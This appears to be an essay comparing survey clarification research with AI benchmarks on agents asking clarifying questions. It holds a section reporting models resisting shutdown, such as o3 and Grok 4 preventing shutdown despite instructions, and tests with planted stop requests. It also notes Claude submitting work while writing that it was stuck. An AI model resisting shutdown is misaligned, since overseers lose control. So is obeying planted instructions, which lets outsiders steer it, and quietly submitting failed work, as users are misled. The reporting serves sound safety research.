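Agents asked questions more often as the object became less certain, but the rate did not rise steadily as the action became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that can see three old branches has an obvious question to ask, whereas an agent given a vague purpose has nothing specific to ask about. This fits the low rate of questions about missing constraints in AM-Bench. In both benchmarks, agents asked most readily about gaps they could see.

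### Shutdown tests and conflicting instructions

Misreading an instruction makes a model look less able than it is in tests of skill, and can make it look disobedient or dangerous in tests of conduct. A 2025 dispute about shutdown instructions shows how hard it is to tell misreading from disobedience.

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, gave models a series of simple arithmetic problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its computer would shut down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still prevented the shutdown in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with that instruction every time.

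The prompt used in the 79 runs set a task and announced an event that would stop it, without specifying which should come first. Some readers objected that the added instruction left a conflict, because a model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade therefore tried clearer wordings. One told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not completed the task, and another added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but the model codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests with the first wording.

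Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that unclear priorities explained models' resistance to shutdown better than a drive for self-preservation. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they strengthened the request and told three leading models how to comply, which was to keep calling for the next task. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there even when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

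Palisade, by contrast, found that resistance rose substantially in every model it tested when it added a warning that the model would "never run again" after the shutdown. The same kind of threat therefore had a large effect under one set of instructions and none under another. Palisade's researchers considered their warning unrealistic and didn't favour a survival drive as the main explanation either.

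Thorstad also reports results from Schlatter and colleagues' later Palisade study of 13 models, which makes it easier to see how much each wording contributed.

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 88–95% across the three models | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
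| Allow it with priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

For GPT-5 and o3, one added instruction removed nearly all the resistance to shutdown, which fits the explanation that they had lacked information about what to do. Grok 4, however, still resisted 67% of the time when instructed to allow the shutdown even at the expense of the task. Survey researchers wouldn't call that instruction ambiguous, because it has only one reasonable reading. The model either failed to apply it or gave it too little weight against the task.

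The drop to 2% after the final change doesn't prove that the previous wording was unclear, because an explicit priority can add emphasis as well as settle a conflict, and these experiments can't separate the two effects. Telling a model which action counts as compliance is a clearer case of supplying missing information, since a model may accept the shutdown and still not know what to do next.

Thorstad thinks the study provides little evidence about dangerous situations. It used a single task in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These points limit what the result shows about future systems, but they don't explain why Grok 4 failed to follow the clearer instruction.

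A small replication supports the narrower claim that wording matters a great deal. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety projects, a participant ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times with Palisade's wording and 100 times with wording modelled on DeepMind's. The model resisted in about 15% of the first set and in none of the second. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the participant changed several parts of the prompt at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

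### Who sent the request

The source of a shutdown request can also be unclear, even when its wording is clear. An agent reads many files and messages, and somebody may have planted the request in one of them. If the agent can't check who sent it, ignoring it may be a sensible precaution.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with and without a way to check. They inserted stop requests with six different wordings into recorded work sessions. One was "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." The others announced an emergency halt, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted token budget.

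With the check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of responses on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Without it, the rates were usually higher, sometimes by a wide margin. These are the results for four of the models on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not comply, with a way to check (%) | Did not comply, without one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
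| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 |

The conditions also differed in other ways. The instructions that introduced the check listed the possible responses, including one for stopping, and each request included a reminder that the check was available. Clearer directions on how to comply may partly explain the lower rates, as in the DeepMind experiment.

High compliance isn't always a good sign either. When the researchers planted unauthorized stop requests in files and other data, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Gemini would have looked clearly better than Qwen on a test with only genuine requests, even though it was easier for an outsider to stop.

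The wording of the order still affected compliance. Without the check, the token-budget notice had the highest non-compliance rate, 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the emergency halt from a human overseer had the lowest, 3.1%. The budget notice includes a direct order to stop, but Biyani and colleagues suggest that a model can take it as pressure to finish quickly. The reason given for the order may therefore imply a different action from the order itself.

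Doubt about the sender can't explain all the remaining cases. In recorded conversations with software developers, 1.4% of responses did not comply, and 60.8% of those came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these failures also come from grading. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, and the evaluator counted this as a failure, much as a strict answer checker rejects a correct answer in the wrong format.

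### Value questionnaires

Value questionnaires have no answer key, so a misreading can't show up as a wrong answer. Researchers give models questions from surveys of people, then compare the answers with a population's or score them on a political or moral scale. If the way a question is asked changes the answers, researchers may mistake that effect for a model's values.

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested this with 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. In the original survey, an interviewer talks to each person and records scores, often from 1 to 10. The models received only text. Libovický prompted four small open models in two ways, asking for a number alone or for a written justification followed by a number.

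The study also compared two ways of generating answers. In greedy decoding, the model always produces the most probable next piece of text, so it gives one fixed answer, while in sampling it draws from several probable continuations, so repeated runs can differ. Libovický then put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences from the population's average answers, so a lower number means closer agreement.

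When the Mistral model justified its answers first, its difference from US respondents was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. On a ten-point scale, the typical gaps would be about 1.3 and 3.9 points. For comparison, the US and UK populations differed by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. The model was therefore about as close to Americans with sampling as some Western countries are to each other, but with greedy decoding it was further from them than any two of the compared countries were from each other.

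The question's wording and meaning stayed the same and only the way of generating the answer changed, so this isn't ambiguity. Asking for a justification is harder to classify, because it doesn't change what the question means but may lead the model to consider more of it. Asking for one brought Mistral closer to US respondents with sampling and moved it further away with greedy decoding. These were small, older models, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones.

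A model can also match the average answer to each question without answering the whole questionnaire as any group of people would. People who give one answer often give certain others, and Libovický measured whether the models' answers were related in the same way. When Mistral matched the US averages most closely, the relationships among its answers differed more from the human pattern than any two of the compared populations differed from each other.

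Forced choice is an older concern. Of the 25 studies that Libovický lists, 22 required the model to choose an option or give a score. Libovický credits Röttger and colleagues (2024), among others, with drawing attention to how strongly formats such as multiple choice influence answers. A forced choice leaves a model little room to state an assumption, cover several readings or ask what a question means. If the model would otherwise have answered that it depends on the circumstances, the recorded option may reflect the format more than the model's values.

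Some survey questions become ambiguous only when the respondent is a model. A question about "your life" is clear to a person, but a model might answer for itself, for people in general or for a typical person in some country. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. This avoids refusals but changes the question, since people can be satisfied with their own lives and gloomy about everyone else's. Other researchers tell the model what kind of person to answer as. This clarifies the intended reading, but the answers then show how the model portrays such a person, which may differ from the values it expresses when answering as itself.

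## Whether respondents and models ask when they can

The AM-Bench estimate credited replies only in runs where the agent had asked a question, and in most runs it hadn't. To benefit from being able to ask, a respondent or a model must first notice that a question might not mean what it seems to mean, and then find asking worth the trouble. A warning may help with the first step, and making it easier to ask may help with the second.

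### Definitions that few people opened

A web survey can let respondents click on a word to see its definition, without an interviewer. *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, by Conrad, Couper and colleagues, gives three reasons to expect this to work well. Clicking on a word takes less effort than asking an interviewer, and people may be less embarrassed to ask a computer what "vegetables" means. Everyone who clicks also gets the same text, so no interviewer can explain the word wrongly.

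In their first experiment, 2,871 people completed an online questionnaire about health, food, travel and similar topics. One page asked how much they consumed of four foods or nutrients, from "much less than I should" to "much more than I should", and told them to click on any word they were unsure about. Only 13.8% of those who answered these questions opened a definition.

People were randomly assigned to see either technical terms, such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid", or ordinary words, such as "vegetables". Technical terms accounted for 89% of the definitions people opened. Readers can tell that they may need help with an unfamiliar term, but nothing about the word "vegetables" alerts them, even though one version of its definition included French fries and potato chips.

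Among the few people who looked up an ordinary word, those who got surprising definitions looked up more words. When one click was enough, they opened 3.67 of the four definitions on average, compared with 1.39 for those whose definitions only confirmed what they probably knew. One surprise may have made them doubt the other words too.

Effort also mattered. People who had to click once to see a list of terms and again to see the definition gave up after the first click 36% of the time. Reading a definition also takes effort. The passage from the official definition of a job that Conrad and Schober reprint in their telephone study is well over 100 words long.

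A second experiment, with 3,050 people and only fairly ordinary words, made definitions even easier to get. When a definition appeared as soon as the mouse pointer was over the word, 36.5% of people saw at least one, compared with 8.9% when they had to click.

Some people probably triggered the mouse-over definitions by accident, but many seem to have read them. For six of the eight words, answers differed depending on which of two definitions appeared. This doesn't show that people understood the questions better, because some definitions contained health claims. For example, one definition of dairy products mentioned diabetes and cancer, which could have changed people's views about how much dairy they should consume.

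### Warnings in the laboratory and on the web

Laboratory studies suggest that a warning can make people ask for clarification much more often. Conrad and colleagues compare three groups who answered the same questions about the same fictional lives. The figures cover only the complicated cases, where a definition would have helped.

| How people could get a definition | What the researchers told them | Complicated cases in which they asked (%) |
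|---|---|---|
| Asking a telephone interviewer | Ordinary words may have unexpected meanings, so asking may be necessary | 47 |
| Clicking on a computer | Much the same warning | 83 |
| Clicking on a computer | Definitions are available | 23 |

With the same computer and the same cases, the warning raised requests for clarification from 23% to 83%. People given a similar warning asked an interviewer less often than they clicked, perhaps because of effort, embarrassment or both.

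A similar warning made almost no difference in the second web experiment. Of the people who read that surveys can use ordinary words in unexpected ways, 18.1% opened a definition, compared with 16.8% of those who read only that definitions were available. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Differences between the two settings could explain this. Laboratory volunteers had agreed to work through a set of cases for researchers, whereas people at home may skim the instructions and want to finish. Precision also mattered less for the web questions. Someone unsure whether potato chips count as vegetables can still be confident that they eat too few vegetables. And the laboratory figures are shares of difficult cases, while the web figures are shares of people, many of whom may not have needed a definition.

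Conrad and colleagues think most web respondents see their task as giving an answer and don't see checking the meaning as part of it. The response times offer some support. People who could have opened definitions but didn't took an average of 60.3 seconds to complete a set of questions, compared with 65.5 seconds for a control group that had no definitions to open. The control group presumably included some of the more careful people, who would have looked words up if they could.

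### Measuring a model's questions

A model that asks about everything will never miss an unclear item, but it will waste its user's time. Researchers therefore count both missed and needless questions. Recall is the share of unclear items on which the model asks. The needless-request rate is the share of clear items on which it asks anyway. Many papers instead report precision, the share of the model's questions that were warranted.

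Precision depends on the share of a test's items that are unclear. Suppose a model asks on 80% of unclear items and 20% of clear ones. If half the items are unclear, its precision is 80%. If only one in 20 is unclear, it falls to about 17%, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Researchers often make half of their test items unclear, so a model with high precision in such a test could still ask mostly needless questions on an ordinary benchmark.

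The questions also differ in quality. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2025), in *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities*, score them for relevance, clarity and brevity, and check whether the model asked for everything it needed. In their example, a manager asks "What is the forecast?" The model must find out the date, but the product and the site are optional because the manager may want a total. A model that asks only about the product has asked a relevant question but still can't give the forecast. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the questions, played the user and graded the conversation, so the grader may have overlooked the same things as the questioner.

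### Gaps that appear during the work

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help during long tasks. It used 150 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 database tasks from another benchmark, and people introduced three to five gaps into each task. The gaps are missing details, ambiguous requests and contradictions. One database task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but the task doesn't specify how short a quick stop is.

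The agent can question a simulated user that has a list of the gaps. If a question is about a listed gap, the simulated user supplies the missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Recall here is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that are about a listed gap.

| Model | Recall, databases (%) | Precision, databases (%) | Recall, code (%) | Precision, code (%) |
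|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0 | 55.3 | 23.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 34.6 | 26.3 |

Trinh and colleagues combine precision and recall into a score called Ask-F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The score is low whenever either number is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude has the best score in the table, 57.5% on databases.

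These models date from early 2026, and later ones may ask more. Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so it can't show whether an agent would ask needless questions about a clear task. It also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the gap it addresses is real but not on the list, which may understate precision.

A further test with Claude shows that the wording alone often doesn't reveal a gap. On the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Similarly, a survey respondent who babysits may think "more than one job" is clear until she tries to apply it to her own week.

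Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and the results suggest that agents can fail at either step. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief and showed little sign of doubt. Claude more often recognized a problem. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the user wanted, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. This is only rough evidence of what the models noticed, because an agent can be stuck for reasons unrelated to the request, and its written reasoning may leave out doubts.

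People's reluctance to click can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because asking takes a model just one more command, like the many it already issues during a task. But the way a model has to ask may still matter, just as mouse-over definitions made a difference for people. In AM-Bench, the same model sometimes asked far more often in one harness than in another.

### Choosing the right question

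A model that detects missing information still has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this step separately by giving models a problem with one missing fact and a list of possible questions. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to find how many she has left. The useful question is how many she had at first, not how many she ate, which the model has already been told.

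The problems cover missing information but not ambiguity. Each can be written as a set of variables and rules, and a question is correct if its answer would determine the result. The researchers can therefore grade the choice of question exactly, without having to judge whether it is helpful.

The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of school mathematics problems. The best result on logic puzzles was 49.9%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the best on block-stacking planning problems was 47.3%, from an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

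Li and colleagues supplied the missing fact in each problem and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. On the incomplete versions of these, the Gemini model chose the right question for only 37.4% of the logic puzzles, the same as before the filtering, while its planning score rose from 47.3% to 53.8%. A model that could solve a complete problem therefore couldn't always identify what was missing from an incomplete one.

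### Familiar words

People rarely look up ordinary words, and models might also overlook a familiar word with an unusual meaning. HiL-Bench contains some everyday words that need a definition, such as "overcrowded" when applied to schools. But it classifies gaps as missing, ambiguous or contradictory information, so its results don't show whether models ask less often about familiar words than about technical ones.

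The benchmark also requires that an agent can't find the answer by guessing or searching. This makes lucky guesses rare, but it excludes cases like the floor lamp, where an agent could simply guess whether "furniture" includes lamps. The survey evidence suggests that ambiguity is easier to miss in a word like "furniture", which seems clear already, than in one like "overcrowded", which plainly needs a threshold.

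Trinh and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for people. They suggest that models fill gaps in coding tasks with common engineering practice, but recognize gaps in database tasks somewhat more easily because the content is specialized. Gemini and Claude fit this account because they asked about a larger share of the gaps in database tasks than in coding tasks. The two GPT models did the opposite, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

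A more direct test would repeat the web experiment with models, using both ordinary words and technical terms, all defined in ways that differ from normal usage. The results might differ from those for people. Many people realize they need help when they see "polyunsaturated fatty acid", but a model that knows the term would have no more reason to ask about it than about "vegetables".

### Telling a model to doubt the request

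Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested whether an instruction to look for gaps produces only useful questions, using a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half the tasks lacked details. A shopping request might no longer mention a colour or material, and a household task might not specify where to put a mug.

In the comparison version, agents rated their confidence in each action and could see their earlier ratings. But low confidence can mean either that the request is unclear or that the task is hard, and only an unclear request calls for a question to the user. The new version therefore also had agents rate the request itself, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details), and required them to ask the user a question if the rating reached 0.5. Both versions told agents to seek clarification if the goal was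 ambiguous, so the experiment compares a general instruction with a more demanding one.

Matsnev reports precision, recall and overall accuracy, which are enough to calculate how often each model asked on unclear and clear tasks. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the extra rating.

| Model | Shop, unclear tasks | Shop, clear tasks | Household, unclear tasks | Household, clear tasks |
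|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10 → 11 | 35 → 26 | 42 → 48 | 14 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18 → 70 | 86 → 58 | 70 → 93 | 11 → 66 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27 → 83 | 26 → 39 | 25 → 61 | 5 → 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16 → 51 | 74 → 51 | 50 → 74 | 32 → 49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22 → 26 | 80 → 84 | 16 → 73 | 15 → 30 |

The models asked more often on unclear tasks in all ten comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. On clear tasks, they asked more often in six comparisons and less often in four. On the household tasks, four of the five models asked more often whether the task was clear or not. DeepSeek went from asking on 70% of the unclear tasks to 93%, but its larger increase, from 11% to 66%, was on the clear tasks, where it didn't need to ask. GPT-5.1 asked more often on unclear tasks and less often on clear ones. Each percentage comes from at most about 50 tasks that the agent attempted once, so small changes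 may be due to chance.

In the shop, four of the five models originally asked more often when the request was clear, possibly because a request that names a colour, a size and a material is harder to match with a product, and the agent asks when its search fails. The agent would then be asking because the task is difficult, and the separate rating should help it tell difficulty from an unclear request. The rating seems to have helped DeepSeek and Qwen do this to some extent.

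The labels "clear" and "unclear" are also debatable. Matsnev made requests unclear by deleting details, but a shopper who doesn't mention a colour may be happy with any colour, so some questions that count as useful in this test would annoy a real customer.

The right threshold to set in the prompt depends on the model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household, DeepSeek's precision rose from 59% to 80% and its recall from 93% to 98%. The same change cut GPT-5.1's recall from 48% to 4%, and it almost stopped asking.

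### Training a model on the value of a question

Researchers can also train a model to ask by rewarding useful questions. The reward then has to include a penalty for asking, because without one, training does little to discourage needless questions.

Trinh and colleagues set the reward for asking directly. During training, the model gained 0.3 points for a question about an unresolved gap and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, each useful question was therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points. Asking increased the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap was above about 15%, so the model could gain from asking even if most of its questions were useless.

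Even so, training made the questions more selective. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others in each field. Both recall and precision rose. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that estimates the value of each question by comparing what happens with and without it. In one example, an agent is choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about the latest acceptable arrival time could affect the choice, but asking which airline the user prefers could not, even though the answer would reveal something about the user.

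Training starts by pausing a task at a point where the agent could ask something. A language model or a fixed list supplies up to six pieces of missing information, and the program usually selects two to test. It then runs the rest of the task five times with the same simulated user. In two runs the agent continues without an added answer, in two it first gets an answer about one piece of information, and in one it first gets an answer about the other. The agent can still ask its own questions in all five.

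The program scores every run and calculates:

value of a question = average score after asking − average score after continuing

Suppose the agent picks the right flight 50% of the time if it continues without asking and 90% of the time if it first asks about arrival times. The question about arrival times is then worth 0.4, the increase in the agent's chance of picking the right flight. A question about airlines that leaves this chance at 50% is worth nothing, however informative the answer is.

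These results are used to train two models. A small controller learns to predict the value of a question from the conversation so far. The agent learns from how well each run went compared with the runs in which it continued. The cycle repeats with the updated agent, because the value of a question changes as the agent improves. For example, the untrained agent wrote a program that always averaged the first column of a data file. After training, its program let the user choose the column, so asking which column to use became less valuable.

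After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. Unless the benchmark sets a penalty for asking, even a tiny predicted benefit is enough. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would skip any question that it expected to raise its score by less than that. Some benchmarks penalize questions indirectly by limiting the number of turns, so that each question leaves fewer for the work.

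The researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter model on IN3, a benchmark with both vague and complete instructions. After training, it asked on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across all instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time, up from 65.7% before training.

Huang and colleagues do not give a separate rate for needless questions in these results, but it can be calculated from the two percentages if we assume what share of the instructions were complete. If half were complete, the model asked needlessly on about 18% of the complete ones. If only a tenth were complete, the figure would be about 31%. The overall accuracy could therefore hide a good deal of unnecessary asking.

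A model that correctly decides to ask may also fail to ask about everything it needs. In a selected example from AskMind, a set of problems with missing conditions, the trained model asked for the number that the researchers had removed from a mathematics problem, while two models trained by other methods assumed a value. But across all of AskMind, the trained model settled every missing point before answering in only 34.9% of tasks.

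## Whether a reply repairs the score

A clarifying question improves a score only if the reply makes the intended meaning clear and the person or model then applies it. Survey researchers have compared several kinds of explanation to see which work best. Studies from 2026 have begun to measure how much of their lost score AI agents recover when someone answers their questions.

### Five ways to explain a question

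The laboratory results of 28% and 87% on complicated cases come from the two ends of a comparison of five interviewing techniques. Schober and colleagues had 55 Census Bureau interviewers call 109 volunteers. One group of interviewers explained nothing. The other four groups differed in whether they could explain only when the respondent explicitly asked or also whenever they thought it would help, and in whether they had to read out at least a full sentence of the official definition or could use their own words. Conversational interviewers could volunteer explanations and use their own words.

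The researchers defined a request strictly. A respondent who asked whether babysitting for two families counted as one job or two could be given the definition, but one who only mentioned that she babysat for two families could not, even though her remark showed why she needed it.

Accuracy on complicated cases rose with the interviewers' freedom, and the three intermediate techniques fell between the two extremes. Respondents did clearly better when interviewers could volunteer explanations than when they had to wait for a request. The benefit of letting interviewers use their own words was less certain and came mostly from the conversational group, so freer wording may help mainly when interviewers can also choose when to explain.

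Volunteering definitions probably mattered because respondents asked for help in fewer than half of the complicated cases. Interviewers who could volunteer definitions gave them in 57.2% of exchanges, compared with 27.3% for those who had to wait to be asked. In an earlier report on the comparison, *When and How Should Survey Interviewers Clarify Question Meaning?*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker concluded that help improved accuracy whether or not respondents had asked for it.

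Interviewers relied even more on volunteered explanations in the field study. In the interviews that Conrad and Schober transcribed, conversational interviewers explained a question 143 times, 137 of them without an explicit request. They often gave the definition before the respondent had said anything.

An explanation also had to address the respondent's difficulty to help much. In 46 of the complicated laboratory cases, interviewers gave accurate information but left out the part of the definition that applied. Respondents were right in 33% of those cases, little better than the 27% with no explanation.

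### What the explanations cost

Explanations made the laboratory interviews much longer. The strictly standardized interviews took a median of 3.4 minutes for the 12 questions. The other four techniques took at least twice as long:

| When interviewers could explain | Reading the official definition (minutes) | Using their own words (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Only on request | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Also without a request | 7.6 | 11.5 |

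Across the techniques, each extra minute went with a gain in accuracy of about seven percentage points on complicated cases. The longer techniques also gave respondents different help, so the gain can't be credited to time alone. Some of the time was wasted on straightforward cases, which people got right anyway. On those cases, conversational interviewers and their respondents used more than four times as many words as in the strict interviews.

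Conrad and Schober report that conversational interviews took 80% longer than standardized ones in the field study, where people answered about their own lives and fewer needed help.

A later telephone experiment found that explanations added less time. In *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020) repeated ten questions at the end of a national consumer survey with 490 respondents. The repeated questions took 2.41 minutes without explanations and 3.42 with them, about 42% longer. People changed 18.3% of their answers in the conversational version and 13.1% in the standardized one.

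The interviewers also took a test of how well they could judge a speaker's situation from recordings with unintelligible words. High scorers completed the conversational questions in 2.99 minutes and low scorers in 3.49, but the two groups' respondents changed nearly the same share of answers. Interviewers who were better at noticing confusion therefore seem to have saved time by skipping unnecessary explanations, without losing the benefit of the necessary ones.

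### Whether interviewers explain correctly and alike

Interviewers made few of the mistakes that standardizers had feared. In the transcribed field interviews, the five conversational interviewers gave accurate definitions for 116 of 121 questions, making one mistake each. In the laboratory, the explanations were fully accurate in 411 of 432 exchanges. Even after an interviewer made a mistake, most respondents still reached the right answer, sometimes because further conversation corrected it.

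Even accurate interviewers could each influence answers differently. Conrad and Schober found no sign of this in the field study's housing questions, but they had few interviewers and could not calculate the standard measure, the correlation between answers collected by the same interviewer.

West and colleagues did calculate the correlation in their national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing rarely raised it, and never by enough to cancel out the reduction in bias. These studies largely resolve the standardizers' worry when the interviewers are professionals who have studied the definitions. AI researchers can also use these results as a standard for simulated users.

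### Removing information and then supplying it

Replies helped AI agents too, though they usually recovered only part of the performance lost to unclear prompts. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LHAW* with 285 underspecified versions of tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of coding tasks.

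A language model first looked for pieces of information that could be cut from each prompt. It classified each piece as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the background context, and gave it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. One score estimated how badly the task would fail without the information, and the other how easily an agent could guess it. The program used these to rank the pieces:

priority = harm if missing × (1 − ease of guessing)

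A file name got a priority of 1 if an error in it would ruin the task and no agent could guess it. The program then deleted one or two pieces and rewrote the prompt so that it still read naturally.

Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. Pu and colleagues called a version "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if the agent reliably worked out what was missing. They also removed versions that had become complete but different tasks. For example, cutting the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

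Finally, they gave agents a tool called `ask_user`, which sends a question to a simulated user. Each model attempted each version three times, and a version counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives averages across models.

| Benchmark | Complete prompt (%) | Unclear prompt (%) | Unclear prompt, questions allowed (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
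| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 | 56 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 | 33 |

The size of the loss is weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks, because Pu and colleagues deliberately included many versions that agents had failed. Half of the versions from MCP-Atlas were outcome-critical. They also chose the original MCP-Atlas tasks because three of the five models could solve them, so those three scored 100% with complete prompts by construction. If those models ran the complete prompts again, they would probably score somewhat lower, and the share of the loss recovered would look higher.

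Counting the best of three attempts also hides some of the loss. An agent that picks the intended reading 40% of the time, and always succeeds when it does, has a 78% chance of solving the task at least once in three attempts.

Replies helped most when the missing information was critical to the task. On the outcome-critical versions from MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to about 75%. On the benign versions, it fell from 95% to 85%, but there were only 20 of these, so the drop could be chance.

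In AM-Bench, agents almost never asked about missing constraints, but in MCP-Atlas, replies raised GPT-5.2's success on tasks with missing constraints from 32.7% to 77.6%. AM-Bench removed prohibitions, and an agent sees no sign that one is missing. The constraints in LHAW are often thresholds or filters, such as what counts as a "top" customer, so an agent can notice when one has been left out.

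The number of gaps had a similar effect. With two pieces missing from an MCP-Atlas prompt instead of one, all five models did worse without replies, but four of the five did better with them. The two groups contain different tasks, which may account for some of the difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if agents ask more readily when a prompt is obviously incomplete.

Some of the improvement may be due to the instructions given with the tool, which told agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would check for exact answers. As with the warning in the field study, the effect of these instructions is mixed with the effect of the replies.

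GPT-5.2's results also show why estimates of what replies would recover, like AM-Bench's, can be too high. The model asked a question in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs but recovered only 32 of the 58 points it had lost. A language model that reviewed the transcripts found that agents often missed a critical gap or misunderstood the reply. The reviewing model also counted bundling questions as a fault, although a busy person may find one message with two questions less trouble than two messages.

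### Telling agents that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user's time, over 300 runs for each. The score is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed. Without replies, it was 39.3%.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Gain from replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
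| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 |

An agent told that the user was busy asked a third fewer questions than one given no information about the user's time, and gained 6.6 fewer points. An agent told that the user was waiting asked 80 more questions than the uninformed agent and gained 2.3 more points. On average, these extra questions therefore added far fewer points than the questions the first agent left out.

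This makes the score depend partly on a sentence about the user's schedule. Two testers could use the same tasks, model and simulated user and still get different results because one described the user as busy. Benchmarks that allow questions need to standardize this description, as survey agencies standardize an interviewer's introduction.

### How late a reply can come

An agent that gets a reply halfway through a task may already have built the wrong thing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of the LHAW tasks to test how the timing of a reply affects results. They disabled the question tool and inserted the missing information as a user message, so every agent got it whether or not it would have asked. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with a complete prompt.

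The table gives the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | – | 68% | 81% |

Clarifying the goal early in the task recovered nearly all of the lost score, but by the middle of the task most of that benefit was gone. An agent that learns late which data source to use may have to redo its analysis, and a correction 90% of the way through seems to have done more harm than good. Timing mattered less for constraints in coding tasks, perhaps because an agent can often adjust finished code to a new rule.

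The paper's abstract states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Its results support this for clarifications about inputs but not about constraints, where even the latest clarification left agents 12 points better off than none. The groups are also small, with 5 to 28 task-model combinations for each type of information on MCP-Atlas.

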